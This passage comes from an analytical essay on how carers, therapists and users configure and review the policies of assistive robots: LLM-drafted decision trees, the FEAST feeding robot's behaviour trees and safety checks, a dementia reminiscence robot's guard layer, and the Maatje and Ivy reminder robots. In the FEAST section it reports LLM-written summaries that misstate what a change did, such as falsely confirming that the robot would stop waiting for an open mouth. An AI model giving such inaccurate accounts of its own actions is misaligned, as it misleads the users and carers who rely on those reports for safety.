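The participants reviewed the policies that came from their own comments, and 86.7 per cent of their responses rated the settings as appropriate. They also said they clearly understood what the robot would do. However, Shankar and colleagues don't say whether users and therapists saw code, a diagram or a plain-language summary. If they saw a summary, that is what they understood and approved, and somebody else would have to check that it matched the trees. The researchers also don't report asking anyone to predict what the robot would do in a particular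 situation, which would have tested understanding better than a rating.

Nobody ran the finished trees on a robot. To do so, engineers would have to connect each question to something the robot can detect. A robot can detect whether it is driving to the counter, because that is a phase of its task. To determine whether it is approaching someone's left side, it has to locate her and detect which way she is facing. The judge checks that each question concerns something observable, but it receives only the trees, without a list of the robot's sensors. The researchers say the robot's planning software would keep its movements within safe limits. That would be a valuable safeguard, but the planner would provide it however well or badly the tree was written.

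### Writing rules in advance or deciding live

The therapists also wanted the system to use the diagnosis to adjust some settings before the user had to complain, and to reduce announcements by itself as the user grew comfortable with the robot.

LLMs can write rules from general knowledge. *Oh LLM, I'm Asking Thee, Please Give Me a Decision Tree* (Knauer et al., 2024) reports that, on some small datasets, trees written by LLMs without any training data beat trees fitted to the data. *Zero-Shot Decision Tree Construction via Large Language Models* (Carrasco, Urrutia and Abeliuk, 2025) reports that trees built from probabilities estimated by LLMs were competitive with trees fitted to data. These researchers could score their trees against known answers, but no dataset contains how close a robot should come to a particular woman with ALS. A rule based on her diagnosis would be a guess until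 somebody checked it with her.

Shankar and colleagues let the LLM include only the changes over time that the user requests, because it might otherwise invent them. Updating the policy for such a change currently means repeating the whole process. This is a serious limitation for someone with ALS, whose abilities may decline within months. But a fixed policy can still make the robot behave differently over time. For example, a therapist could add a question to the notification tree: *Has the robot worked here for more than two weeks? Yes: low. No: medium.* The robot would then become quieter on a known date, and anyone could read the rule beforehand.

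A fixed tree can't respond to something that none of its questions covers, such as a headache that makes every announcement unbearable that day. A robot that interprets speech as it works might be able to. Lindahl (2026) describes a robot arm from Carnegie Mellon University that adjusted its movements in response to what residents of a care community said. One of those residents called this the most interesting part.

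Some researchers have gone further and let an LLM choose the robot's movements directly. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), an early evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as a robot controller, the model receives three camera views and the robot's state, then chooses where the robot's hand should go next. It can use what the cameras show, including things that no designer anticipated. As with the WPI robot's prompt, a therapist could read the model's instructions but would have to judge its behavior from trials.

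As a middle option, engineers can restrict what a live LLM can request. *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026) describes a system in which the model may name an object and set a few bounded values, while other software plans the robot's path. A therapist could review the bounds, such as a minimum distance from the user's face, but couldn't predict each choice the model makes within them.

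Alternatively, the LLM can supply facts from which conventional software derives the policy. *Automated Generation of MDPs Using Logic Programming and LLMs for Robotic Applications* (Saccon, De Martini et al., 2025) uses an LLM to turn a description in ordinary language into logical facts. A program then calculates the best action for each situation and exports a table for the robot to follow. Because the program chooses the actions, the LLM's inconsistency does not affect that step, but a wrong fact would still produce a wrong table, as a wrong formula would in JESSIE.

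The two approaches could work together for the three Pittsburgh settings. If the user says "further away", the robot could move back at once, within limits that her therapist has approved, and keep the change for the rest of the day. In the evening, the LLM could draft a permanent rule with her words in the BECAUSE clause. The study had about four beliefs per person, so a therapist would need only a few minutes to read them all, and could ask the user whether she meant both sides or only the left.

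## Feeding robots whose users can change the procedure at home

A feeding robot, unlike the Pittsburgh robot, brings a fork to someone's face a dozen or more times in a meal. If a change in its settings makes the fork come too close or too early, the person may be unable to lean away. *FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) describes a Cornell University robot whose users change its procedure during a meal by speaking or typing a request, and are then fed using the changed procedure.

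FEAST is a robot arm, mounted on a wheelchair or a stand, that can pick up a fork, a mug with a straw, or a cloth for wiping the mouth. To learn what people would want to change, the researchers showed videos of the robot to 21 people who need help with eating, two of whom were also co-authors. Their answers conflicted. One person wanted the robot to move as fast as it could until it was close to the head, while another has a tracheostomy (a breathing opening in the neck) and must eat slowly. One wanted the robot to choose the bites during conversation, while another felt that pressing a switch and waiting would take control away.

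Jenamani and colleagues sorted the requests into 46 types. By their count, FEAST can meet 36 of them, while two earlier feeding robots can meet 17 and 15. The comparison favours FEAST because its designers worked from the same list, but the list is still good evidence that no single procedure would suit everyone.

### A tree for one bite

FEAST stores each skill as a behaviour tree, a procedure built from questions, actions and nodes that control their order. Unlike the Pittsburgh decision trees, which only choose a setting, a behaviour tree carries out the task. Software runs through the tree repeatedly from the top, and each node returns success, failure or "still running". A sequence node runs its branches in order and fails if one of them fails. A fallback node runs its branches until one succeeds.

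This tree for one bite is invented, and simpler than FEAST's:

- Sequence: give one bite
  - Question: is the head where the robot expects it?
  - Fallback: get food onto the fork
    - Question: is there food on the fork already?
    - Action: pick up a piece from the plate
  - Action: move to the ready position in front of the face
  - Action: bring the fork to 10 cm from the mouth
  - Action: hold still until the fork's sensor feels a bite
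  - Action: move back to the ready position

The software keeps track of which steps are finished, but it repeats the first check on every pass. If a woman turns to answer her son while the fork is approaching, that check fails, and so does the sequence, which stops the arm.

The fallback checks whether the last bite is still on the fork and, if it is, skips the trip to the plate. FEAST had no reliable version of this check, so after some failed deliveries the robot went back for more food with the fork still loaded. Users worked around this by telling it to skewer an empty spot on the plate. Someone who read the tree beforehand might have noticed that the check was missing.

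Suppose the woman now says, "Wait until I open my mouth." The LLM, GPT-4o, receives her request together with the trees, and proposes a new action straight after the ready position: *wait for gesture, mouth open*. At the next bite, this action reports "still running" until the camera detects an open mouth, so the sequence can't reach the approach. The rest of the tree stays as it was. (The real robot waits for an open mouth by default.)

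### What users may change

Before the LLM's proposal reaches the robot, conventional software checks that the nodes and settings it names exist. If they don't, the software prompts the LLM again, up to three times. A second check applies the safety limits. Users can add only three kinds of node: a pause, a wait for a gesture, and an arm retreat, which can start only from positions the researchers have tested. Settings must stay within fixed ranges. For example, speed can be low, medium or high, and the time before the robot picks up a bite unprompted can be 5 to 100 seconds. If a change fails the check, the tree stays as it was, and the LLM writes the user a short summary of what happened.

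| Request | Proposed change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Wait until I open my mouth" (invented) | add a wait for a gesture | accepted |
| "Move to retract position after every bite" | add a retreat | added for the fork, but not for drinks or wipes |
| "Change automatic timer to every five seconds" | set the timer to 5 | accepted for bites and drinks, but not for wiping |
| "Bring wipe 3 cm from my face before transfer" | set the distance to 3 cm | refused as outside the safety limits |

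The robot also has protections that the user cannot change. The arm stops if it hits something unexpected, and it yields to a push while the fork is in someone's mouth. The fork is designed to break at a weak point under too much force. The user and a researcher each have an emergency stop. These protections work even if the LLM misinterprets a request, which is a major strength of the design.

Jenamani and colleagues go too far in saying that the limits guarantee safety, because the check they describe compares each setting with its own range and doesn't test combinations. A user could ask for the highest speed, the shortest distance and no wait for an open mouth, and each request might pass. That combination may be harmless if the fork stops short of the lips, but if the robot places food inside the mouth, skipping the wait could let the fork hit closed teeth.

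During the first meal of the home study, the researchers also changed one of the robot's limits. One of the co-authors had asked the robot to bring everything as close as possible, but its 7 cm limit was still too far away, so the researchers lowered it to 6 cm. This was probably right, because the robot can't feed someone who can't reach the fork. But at home without a researcher, the user would have had no way to change the limit.

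### Six meals at home

In January 2025, the two co-authors each ate three meals with the robot at home: one while doing nothing else, one in front of the television and one with a researcher for company. Aimee Whitneck has multiple sclerosis and leans forward to take food from the fork. Benjamin Howe has a spinal cord injury and can barely move his head, so the robot puts the fork in his mouth. Both had practised with a training meal and had worked with the team since 2022, so they were far from typical new users.

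The robot picked up food in 106 of 122 attempts and delivered it in 70 of 76. Whitneck and Howe finished every meal or ate until they were full, and both said the robot gave them more control and independence than their human carers did. The researchers intervened 18 times, seven of them during the first meal. In four of those seven, the robot missed the mug because a marker on the mug's handle was damaged. Eight of the 18 interventions involved the web page that users control the robot with.

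The most worrying failure was the arm falling after it gave Howe a drink. The researchers also abandoned another of his meals, which isn't among the six, because the arm had fallen. They suspected a drop in voltage and tested the robot thoroughly before going on. The failure had nothing to do with anybody's settings, so checking users' edits would not have caught it.

When Whitneck leaned towards the straw, the robot mistook the movement for a nod, which meant "finished", and withdrew the drink too soon. Whitneck wanted to end sips with a button instead, and needed five requests and two questions to arrange it. The first request applied the button to food and wipes as well. After the fourth, the robot apparently ended drinks by itself after a set time, which Whitneck hadn't asked for. The fifth request named each tool separately and worked. All these edits passed the safety check because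 every setting was within its limits.

Howe ran into a simpler error when he tried to turn off the pages that asked him to confirm each step. The robot received "Top show continue confirmation pages", presumably because the speech software had misheard "Stop", and switched the confirmations on.

Whitneck noticed the first mistake because the robot's summary listed all three tools. But an LLM writes the summaries too, so like any post-hoc explanation, they may not match what actually changed. FEAST has a single setting for how deep it dips food. Howe asked for more ketchup on his chicken, and later asked the robot not to dip his apple. The robot replied that it would dip apples only lightly, but the change must have applied to the chicken too. The setting hadn't caused the problem. A researcher explained to Howe that he had been selecting the ketchup on the screen by mistake. Conventional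 software could read the change directly from the tree and display a line such as *Dipping depth, all foods: was 3 cm, now 1 cm*, which would have shown Howe that it also affected the chicken.

### A therapist who was new to the robot

The researchers also gave the robot to an occupational therapist who had not helped develop it. After the training manual and a training meal, the therapist made up ten situations, such as a client who can't open their mouth wide and needs the food skewered lengthwise, and adapted the robot to each. The therapist made 13 requests and asked two questions, and researchers intervened twice. The therapist gave the robot full marks for success and 4.6 out of 5 for ease, and preferred the adapted robot every time.

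Eight situations needed only one request. In another, the therapist wanted the robot to bring food without waiting for an open mouth. The robot twice replied that it would, but it had only removed a confirmation page. The therapist then asked whether the client still had to open their mouth, learned that they did, and succeeded on the third attempt. The false replies delayed the therapist by a few minutes. If a user had asked the robot to wait and been told that it would, the same kind of error could have sent a fork towards someone who was still talking.

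The refusal at 3 cm happened in the remaining situation. The therapist asked how close the wipe could come, and the robot answered 15 cm. But in Whitneck's home it had reported bringing wipes to 7 cm. Either the limits were different by then or the answer was wrong, and Jenamani and colleagues don't say which. Carers need a reliable answer about a limit to judge whether it suits the person.

This is still better evidence than most projects have that a robot is configurable, because a therapist made ordinary changes without writing code. It is weaker evidence that the robot is reviewable, because the therapist worked through sentences rather than the trees and was the only judge of whether each change had worked.

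### Food, posture and company

Homes caused problems for the robot that a laboratory might not. Changes in the light kept its camera from detecting food, and a strawberry got stuck in the whipped cream. Where a companion sat also affected the meal. The arm got in the way of Whitneck's companion, so Whitneck had the arm retreat after every bite. Howe, whose companion sat across the table, sometimes forgot that the robot was there.

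Talking is harder to allow for, because people open their mouths to speak as well as to eat. Whitneck kept the standard signal, which requires a very wide mouth. Howe created his own signal, holding his mouth open for five seconds. He recorded examples, and the LLM used them to write a small detection program. The screen gave the program's accuracy as 83.33 per cent. Users record three to five examples each of the gesture and of other movements, so the program must have classified five out of six correctly. Howe could test the program before using it, which was a more useful safeguard than the percentage.

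During the meal in company, Whitneck set the robot to wait 100 seconds before continuing, but still watched the countdown while trying to follow the conversation. Whitneck planned to set a much longer wait next time. The published range for this kind of timer ends at 100 seconds, so a longer setting probably wouldn't work. That limit is hard to justify on safety grounds. Howe had only a protein shake at his meal in company, so the only evidence on eating solid food with a companion is Whitneck's 12 bites.

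A robot could also offer bites without a timer or a deliberate signal from the user. In *WAFFLE* (2025), the original study of the glasses that detect chewing and talking, most participants without motor impairments preferred the glasses to opening their mouths on purpose or being fed at fixed intervals, whether they ate alone or in company. The two participants with motor impairments used the glasses at home, with a different robot arm.

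Gupta and colleagues also analyse a robot that monitors the user's face for signs of discomfort and keeps adjusting how fast the fork approaches and where it stops. The 26 people who tried it had no impairments, and nobody told them that it was adapting. FEAST's users have to ask for such changes, which takes effort, but they know what they asked for. If a robot makes the changes unprompted, a carer would need a log of what it detected in the person's face to find out why the fork stopped further away today.

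Feeding robots for restaurants are further off. In *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira, 2026), six people with disabilities made illustrated stories about eating out with an imagined robot. They wanted unobtrusive signals and a robot that adapts to the other people at the table but puts its user first. One participant often takes her food home instead of eating it in front of friends. Kashyap and colleagues also describe a study in which 11 older adults directed a feeding robot by voice through an LLM. Ambiguous instructions led to actions that the users hadn't intended, much as they did for Whitneck.

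### Who sets it up

Whenever FEAST moved to a new setting, the researchers entered the height of the table and the range of the user's head movements, and adjusted where the arm moved to locate the plate. One of the earlier feeding robots lets users change such positions and switch between saved settings for different places without a researcher. At Howe's meals, the researchers also warmed his dinner and refilled his mug. In an ordinary home a carer would do this work, but the study didn't measure how much there was.

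*Developing Accessible Teleoperation Interfaces for Assistive Robots with Stakeholders* (Ranganeni, 2024) describes that work more fully. Over three summers, a team led from the University of Washington put a Stretch, the same kind of wheeled robot as in the Pittsburgh videos, in the home of Henry and Jane Evans. Henry can't speak and is paralysed from the neck down, apart from his left thumb. Jane is his wife and main carer. Henry had used a robot for feeding before. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) reports 70 feedings without a fault in his home over three days, with a larger robot.

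Henry controls Stretch's arm himself, using a head tracker and a mouse taped to his hand. He designed a feeding tool that holds a skewer of soft food cubes, and improved it with the occupational therapist Vy Nguyen and the engineers. A silicone straw pushes the food towards the molar where his bite is strongest. The tool also has two protections that no request to an LLM can switch off. A guard keeps the skewer from poking him, and the skewer slides back if anything presses on it.

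Nguyen worked out what Henry and Jane wanted to do, planned how the robot could help, and adapted objects in the house, such as a light switch. In the first summer, the researchers changed the software remotely and Nguyen installed it. In the next two summers, an engineer was also in the house. Henry could rearrange his own controls, and how much control he wanted depended on the situation. He was happy to let the robot drive itself down the long hallway, but insisted on full control around his three-year-old granddaughter.

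Ranganeni would like to remove the engineers from this arrangement. In her model, the therapist adapts the robot with the client, teaches the carer to set it up and maintain it day to day, and returns when the client's abilities change. Henry, however, thinks nobody will use a device regularly unless it takes the carer no time and makes her life a lot easier. Nine of the 26 therapists Ranganeni interviewed or surveyed said that before prescribing any assistive technology, they consider whether a relative or carer can help set it up and maintain it.

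### When three people want different settings

How far from the mouth the fork stops is an assistance level, although Jenamani and colleagues don't call it one. The further away it stops, the more the person has to move their neck. A tired person may want it closer, while their therapist may want it to stay where it is. One therapist in Ranganeni's study feared that people who rely on a device they don't need will lose abilities they still have. A carer who has to leave at a set time may care more about the timer than the distance.

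| Decision | FEAST | Stretch in the Evanses' home |
|---|---|---|
| When the next bite comes | the person eating, or a timer | Henry |
| Speed and distance | the person eating, within limits | Henry |
| Safety limits | the researchers | the engineers, with Henry and the therapist for the feeding tool |
| Preparing the room | the researchers | the therapist and an engineer |
| The carer's part | an invitation to the early interviews | a say in the design, and a trial of a phone version |
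| The clinician's part | a trial with imagined clients | planning the tasks and adapting the home |

Both systems give the person being fed most of the say, which is the right starting point for adults who can state what they want. But neither has a procedure for handling disagreement. Jenamani and colleagues describe no separate logins, so a carer who speaks into the tablet could change the timer as easily as the person being fed, and none of the logs they describe records who asked for a change.

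Stretch's software accepts only one operator at a time, so whoever connects first has control. Jane wanted to use the robot from her phone to lower the head of Henry's bed when he had fallen asleep sitting up. If the phone version follows the same rule and Henry falls asleep with his own page open, she won't be able to connect. If his page is closed, she can move the bed while he sleeps. This is fine for a couple who planned it together, but a paid carer would need his permission in advance.

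A clinician's limits would be easy to add to FEAST. For the man with a tracheostomy, for example, a therapist could remove "high" from the permitted speeds, and the safety check would then reject a request to go as fast as possible. Doing this without his agreement would be harder to justify. He can argue with a human carer who feeds him too slowly, but the robot would reject the same request at every meal. The robot should therefore show him who set any such limit, why, and when they will review it.

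The carer's timer, by contrast, protects her schedule rather than his health. She should be free to tell him that she has to leave at seven, but not to shorten the pauses without asking him. All three should be able to stop the robot at any moment, since a mistaken stop does little harm beyond letting the food go cold. The robot should bring the fork closer or faster only with the consent of the person being fed.

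## Robots in daily use in care homes and clients' homes

Researchers were present at FEAST's home meals, but care staff who use a robot every day work without them. When the robot does something odd, staff have to work out why or switch it off. Two recent projects have moved partway toward this kind of daily use. An American robot talks with people who have dementia, using an LLM to decide what to say, and a Dutch robot gives reminders that carers write themselves.

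### A robot that talks about old photographs

The American system, Speaking Memories, offers reminiscence therapy, in which someone with dementia talks about photographs and other reminders of their life. Zhao, Lopez and colleagues describe it in *An Edge-Host-Cloud Architecture for Robot-Agnostic, Caregiver-in-the-Loop Personalized Cognitive Exercise*. Like the medication robot, it comes from WPI and uses Pepper and GPT-4o.

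Before the session, carers and relatives use a website called MemoryLane to upload photographs and answer questions about the person, including what matters to them, which activities they enjoy and what makes personal care comfortable. In the session, the person chooses a photograph on the tablet, presses *Start Recording* and talks.

After each turn of the conversation, the software updates a "session-level user state", which has four parts:

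- the person's profile from the website
- the conversation so far
- the photograph on the screen and the notes that go with it
- an estimate of how engaged the person is and how they feel

The policy takes this state as input and returns what the robot should say, show on its screen and do with its body. It gets no information directly from the cameras or microphones, so engineers can move it to a robot with different sensors. This design could also help reviewers, because the state contains all the information available to the policy. A nurse could check a list of its contents for gaps like the missing pill box.

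The version the researchers tested is harder to read than the design. GPT-4o serves as the policy, and its prompt includes up to three pictures of the person's face, taken two seconds apart. Zhao and colleagues write that the model infers emotion without explicit labels. The fourth part of the state, emotion, therefore has no value that anyone can look up. If GPT-4o mistakes a frown of concentration for distress and changes the subject, a carer will find no "distressed" entry to dispute.

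### The guard layer

Before the robot speaks, a guard layer is supposed to run a last check on the policy's output and enforce limits on safety and cognitive load, meaning how much the person has to take in at once. For example, a hypothetical rule might reject any reply with more than 15 words or more than one question.

Zhao and colleagues describe the guard layer in one sentence, without listing its rules or reporting how often it blocked anything. They also don't say whether it is a separate program or a set of instructions in GPT-4o's prompt. The difference is important because a program can block every reply of 16 words, as FEAST's safety check rejects a distance of 3 cm, but a prompt can only instruct the model to be brief. The researchers report that GPT-4o's language was sometimes too complex for people with dementia. The guard layer is meant partly to catch such replies, so either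 it had no rule for them or the rule didn't work.

They report no way for carers to see why the guard layer blocked a reply. Carers can edit the profile and look at summary statistics on the website. The session log contains recordings, transcripts, pictures of the person, the robot's replies and timings. It could easily omit blocked replies, because the robot never gave them. A useful log entry would contain the blocked reply, the rule that blocked it and the reply that replaced it. A carer who saw that the guard layer had blocked three questions about a woman's late husband could say whether they would have upset the woman or whether he is her favourite subject.

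### Eleven people with dementia, one session each

The researchers tried the robot in three phases. In the first, two dementia experts and some older adults commented on it at a senior centre. In the second, six healthy older adults completed sessions at another senior centre. Only the third phase took place in dementia care, with 11 people in assisted living and memory care.

Zhao and colleagues excluded the data of five of the six healthy adults because they had no signed consent forms on file, which left 12 people. But the published averages of 16.81 turns and 17.94 minutes per session could come from 16 sessions and not from 12, so they seem to include people the researchers had excluded. The 12 sessions listed individually average 16.3 turns and 18.5 minutes.

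This test took place in a care facility, but it didn't study daily use. Each person had one session, seated 80 cm from the robot in a quiet room with constant lighting and background noise, with a researcher and a carer present. The researchers required every participant to have personal photographs or similar material and a carer willing to take part, which rules out residents without visitors, who may need the company most.

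Six of the people with dementia used Pepper with its own computer, microphones and camera. The other five used a version with a more powerful computer and better sensors attached.

| | Pepper alone | Pepper with added equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a reply | 9.25 s | 5.89 s |
| Interactions with no technical interruption or help from a researcher | 84.82% | 100% |
| Replies that raters judged relevant | 88.30% | 92.28% |

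The researchers define the middle row as a share of sessions, but 84.82 per cent isn't possible with so few sessions. It is more likely a share of conversation turns, which would mean Pepper alone had a problem about once every seven turns. Nine seconds is also a long silence for someone who may lose track of the conversation while waiting. In all three phases the robot couldn't connect reliably to the building's Wi-Fi, so the team brought its own router.

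The 100 per cent covers only technical trouble. One woman using the better equipment lost interest after three exchanges. Another, using only Pepper, was agitated before the session began and stopped after four. The researchers afterwards used AI models to score everyone's engagement. According to these scores, the agitated woman looked at the robot or its tablet the whole time but said nothing related to her photographs. The woman who lost interest had a positive expression in 89 per cent of the video frames. A man who looked at the robot less than half the time talked about his photographs in 83 per cent of his turns. Under a policy that treated gaze or positive expressions as willingness to continue, the robot would have continued with the two women and might have stopped with the man.

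Carers made up for some of this. Zhao and colleagues write that the quality of a session depended heavily on how carers prepared the person, read their behaviour and intervened, and that some people needed help to start or use the screen. They don't report how often carers stepped in, so it is unclear how well the robot would have worked without their help.

The carers gave the robot an average of 4.5 out of 5 for whether they would recommend it, and 3.5 for natural dialogue. The 3.5 covers three questions, including whether the robot adapted appropriately to the person's mood, and the researchers don't give that question's score separately. In 2025, carers could configure what the robot talked about but had little control over how it talked. They noticed that some residents needed a slower pace or longer pauses, but they had no setting for this and asked for more control through the website.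 The researchers now suggest "interaction profiles" that staff could adjust without programming.

### Maatje: a timetable that carers write

Robot Maatje ("buddy") reminds autistic adults in the Netherlands to brush their teeth, take their medicine or write a shopping list. Carers program the reminders and choose the wording for each client. IO+'s *Deploying a care robot gives staff more room for guidance* (2026) reports that Ellen Janssen of Fontys, a Dutch university of applied sciences, studied the robot for three years with the Regional Autism Centre in Helmond. According to ICT&health's *Sociale robot Maatje*, 20 clients twice filled in a questionnaire about self-reliance and quality of life, and the project team interviewed 25 carers.

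Maatje gives each reminder at the same time every day and in the same neutral tone. This helped clients who react badly when a carer corrects them. Some clients who ignored a paper diary or a phone notification were more likely to act when a robot in the room spoke to them. Maatje also asks a few clients how they are feeling, then alerts the carers or gives advice the carers have programmed, such as calling the client's mother or listening to music.

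Clients kept to their routines better, and questionnaires and interviews indicated that they were more self-reliant and had a better quality of life. Staff in supported housing received fewer unplanned requests for help, and one carer said they had to grumble less about housework. The number of planned appointments stayed about the same, although one of the project's long-term goals was to reduce face-to-face contact. Carers spent more of the appointment time on difficult subjects such as coping with stress. Most clients were still using the robot after four to seven months, much longer than the week people had CARMEN at home.

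Janssen told IO+ that quality of life clearly improved because the robot fulfils a social function. Neither article gives the scores or mentions a comparison group, and two questionnaires can't show what caused a change. Another plausible explanation is that the carers had to think through each client's day in detail before they could program the robot, and that this alone produced better routines.

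*Effectiveness and cost effectiveness of using a social robot*, the protocol for a trial with 30 participants, describes a stronger design for small groups like this. Each person is randomly assigned to two, three, four or five weeks of usual care before the robot arrives. Every week, someone assesses their progress towards three to five personal goals. If people's progress speeds up when their robot arrives, whether in the third week or the sixth, the robot is a more likely cause than the passing of time.

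### How far Maatje adapts

Maatje's policy, as these accounts describe it, is a timetable with a few branches that depend on what the client says about their mood. A carer who reads *8:00, brush your teeth* knows what the robot will do tomorrow, so the policy is about as easy to check as the five rules of the invented medication robot, and easier to change. But the robot would still remind a client who had already brushed his teeth at 7:50. Neither article describes the robot detecting that a task is finished, giving more help when a client ignores it, or gradually reducing its help.

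Maatje is therefore not an assist-as-needed robot, which may suit these clients. Someone who values predictability and dislikes correction might find a robot that increased its help every five minutes as irritating as a nagging carer. But a client who has learned the routine keeps getting every reminder until a carer removes it. He may depend less on his carers and more on the robot. His carers could test this by agreeing with him to drop the shower reminder for a week and seeing whether he still showers.

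Other features are harder to check. In *Tranforming Care with Social Robots*, Richard Kuijpers, whose company makes Maatje, told van der Hoeven that the robot has a radar for movement and a stress sensor, and can alert carers automatically if it detects something irregular. He doesn't say what counts as irregular. Carers need to know that threshold more than the time of any reminder, because it affects how often they respond to false alarms or miss a real problem. Carers and relatives can also send live messages through a phone app, according to Proteion's user manual, *Handleiding Zorgrobot Maatje*. A carer won't find these messages in the timetable, so if a client says that the robot told him to come downstairs at nine, the carer would need a robot log that includes the messages and who sent them.

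### The work for staff

Programming is only part of the work Maatje requires. Some clients find the robot childish or dislike its camera, so carers have to introduce it carefully. They then have to fit the tasks and wording to the client, and many of the benefits depend on the client's motivation. ICT&health's *Sociale robots in de zorg* explains that when staff use the robot for everyday support rather than medical treatment, a question about mood also requires the client's explicit, recorded consent. The client can withdraw consent at any time, and somebody then has to make sure the robot stops collecting the answers. Janssen says the project requires a lot from carers, but the articles don't give the number of hours.

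Ivy is another robot that care staff program. Daniëls, Odekerken-Schröder and colleagues (2024), in *Uitgebreide Samenvatting Onderzoek Programma Sociale Robotica in de Gehandicaptenzorg*, studied 19 cases at six Dutch disability care organisations. They recorded each client's goals and existing support, then interviewed clients, relatives and staff after two months with the robot. Ivy worked well for people who needed structure, and several became more confident. It was less suitable for people with complex or fluctuating needs because it wasn't flexible enough. Technical problems and staff turnover reduced its value in some cases. Daniëls and colleagues also warn of disappointing results where staff lack training or don't tailor the robot to the client.

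Staff turnover is an especially awkward problem for Ivy because people who struggle with changes of staff are among those who benefit most from it, according to a summary from Koraal, one of the six organisations. The robot stays the same when a carer leaves, but that carer may be the only one who knows why the 7:40 prompt mentions coffee before the shower. A new colleague can read the prompt but, without knowing the reason, might delete it by mistake. A short reason next to each prompt, like the BECAUSE clause in the Pittsburgh system, would prevent this.

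Kempenhaeghe, another of the six, is gradually introducing Ivy at its residential centre for people with epilepsy. Staff first write down a goal for each resident, and some residents help decide what the robot should say and when. In ICT&health's *Centrum voor Epilepsiewoonzorg onderzoekt impact sociale robots*, the project leader Vera Driessen says that programming and adjusting the robot takes time at first, but that staff get the time back later. The centre is still collecting the measurements that would test this. A grant pays for training and support, which a home that buys a robot without a grant would have to fund itself. By 2028, the centre wants about 100 residents to have worked with Ivy, 20 of them every day.

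### The five rules move into a care home

A policy that people can read may still fail in a new place. In the invented example of the medication robot, suppose the woman with early dementia moves into a care home and her daughter brings the robot with its five rules unchanged.

The home keeps all medicines in a locked trolley, and at eight a nurse brings the woman her tablet in a paper cup. Her old bottle stays closed in a drawer. The robot reminds her about the tablet she has just swallowed. At 8:05 it tries to point to the bottle, and at 8:10 it starts to guide her towards it through a full dining room. A man at the next table says, "No, leave me alone." The speech software registers this as her answer, so the robot stops and alerts the carer listed in its settings, who is still her daughter, at work 40 miles away.

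Every rule is as readable in the care home as it was in the kitchen. But a rule connects a fact to an action, and somebody judged that connection sensible in one particular place. A closed bottle, which was a fairly good sign of an untaken dose in the kitchen, means nothing in the care home. The five minutes suited her walk to a kitchen shelf. Gangaraju and colleagues expect their robot's policy to carry over to other settings, but staff in each new setting would have to check what its facts mean there and whether its numbers still fit.

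A policy can fail in four ways. Its perception may be wrong, so it acts on false information. Its rules may not cover the situation. A threshold may be too high or too low. Or the policy may be out of date because nobody changed it when the person's life changed.

| Difference from a scripted task | Example | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Background noise and other residents | the robot takes a neighbour's "no" for hers | perception |
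| Shared rooms | it talks about her medicine in front of others | rule coverage |
| Fluctuating ability | five minutes is too short on a bad day | thresholds |
| Moved objects | a cleaner has put the bottle in a drawer | perception, or upkeep if the bottle has a new regular place |
| Refusal | she turns away without speaking | perception |
| Staff turnover | an alert goes to someone who has left | upkeep |
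| Network faults | the speech service is down and the robot registers silence | rule coverage |
| Nobody has time to read logs | the same mistake happens every morning for a month | upkeep |

Noise is the problem with the clearest support from observation. Bob Hofstede, who studies care robots at the Dutch research organisation Vilans, watched people use them at home and in nursing homes. He told ICT&health that surrounding sounds in shared living areas often distract people from talking robots, and that robot pets hold their attention better there. Talking robots do better at home, where there is less distraction. If the woman doesn't hear a reminder, the log looks the same as if she had ignored it, and the robot gives her more help when she only needed a louder voice. Staff could use the robot in her own room, as Hofstede suggests, which would also solve the privacy problem. They could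 also add a rule to repeat a reminder once, more loudly, before raising the level of help.

No single threshold suits someone whose abilities change from day to day. Suppose the woman needs three minutes to respond on five days of the week and eight minutes on the other two. A five-minute threshold is longer than her average of about four and a half minutes, but on both bad days the robot will step in while she is still managing by herself. A ten-minute threshold would prevent this but leave her waiting on days when she has forgotten the reminder. A nurse who has already seen her that morning could press a button for a good or a bad day, and the robot could use a different threshold for each. This relies on the nurse's judgement but needs no new sensor.

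If an object has moved to a new regular place, someone can mark a new search area for a robot like WPI's. If it turns up somewhere different each day, the robot has to be better at searching. Robots may cope better with fetching things for staff. In a three-year test in a Bavarian care home, Deutschlandfunk Nova reports, a robot that resembles a wheelchair with gripper arms was especially useful for saving staff trips to collect food, drinks and materials. Those things probably have a regular place, and a nurse who gets the wrong item will notice at once, while a resident with dementia may not.

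A robot that recognises a refusal also needs rules for what to do next. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a robot should be able to back off, try again later or hand over to a carer. The right response depends on what the person has refused. A woman who doesn't want to look at photographs needs no follow-up, but if she refuses her heart medicine, a nurse should know within the hour.

Robots also need a rule for network faults. Speaking Memories depends on a commercial LLM in the cloud, though the researchers plan to try smaller models that run on site. When the connection fails, the robot should tell people that it can't talk at the moment, because a person with dementia may otherwise think that she has said something wrong.

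### Finding and repairing the fault

If staff can read both the rules and the log, they can work out which part has failed. In the dining room, the log entry for 8:10 would read: *dose due, bottle closed, no refusal, five minutes passed: guides her.* All four facts are true if the robot's schedule still lists the dose as due, so the sensors aren't to blame. The fault is in the rules, which still count a closed bottle as evidence that she hasn't taken her tablets. Since a nurse now brings them, the simplest repair is to delete the medication prompts. The next entry records a refusal, but anyone who was at the table knows that the woman didn't refuse. An engineer has to fix that perception fault, although moving her to a quieter table may help in the meantime. A relative or nurse can correct the telephone number.

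Without the rules, staff would know only that the robot had pestered a woman about a tablet and then stopped. They might reasonably blame the speech recognition and ask for a better microphone, but the closed bottle would cause the same problem the next morning.

The two real robots differ in the same way. If Maatje's shower reminder upsets a client, a carer can look at the timetable, remember that the client slept badly, and move the reminder to nine. If Speaking Memories upsets someone, the cause may be the photograph, the notes, a misread expression, GPT-4o's choice of words or a gap in the guard layer. Carers can correct the first two through the website, but the others need an engineer, who may also be unable to tell which one was the cause. However, Speaking Memories can hold a conversation about someone's wedding, which a timetable can't do, so a home might accept a policy that its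 staff can't fully read, provided that somebody sits in on the sessions.

Some robots bought for care never reach daily use. In an article about a project at the Catharina Hospital in Eindhoven, Computable reports that care organisations bought Pepper robots with high expectations, found that they could perform only a limited routine, and put many of them in a broom cupboard. One aim of the project is to let staff without IT training adjust what the robot does.

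### Who reads the log

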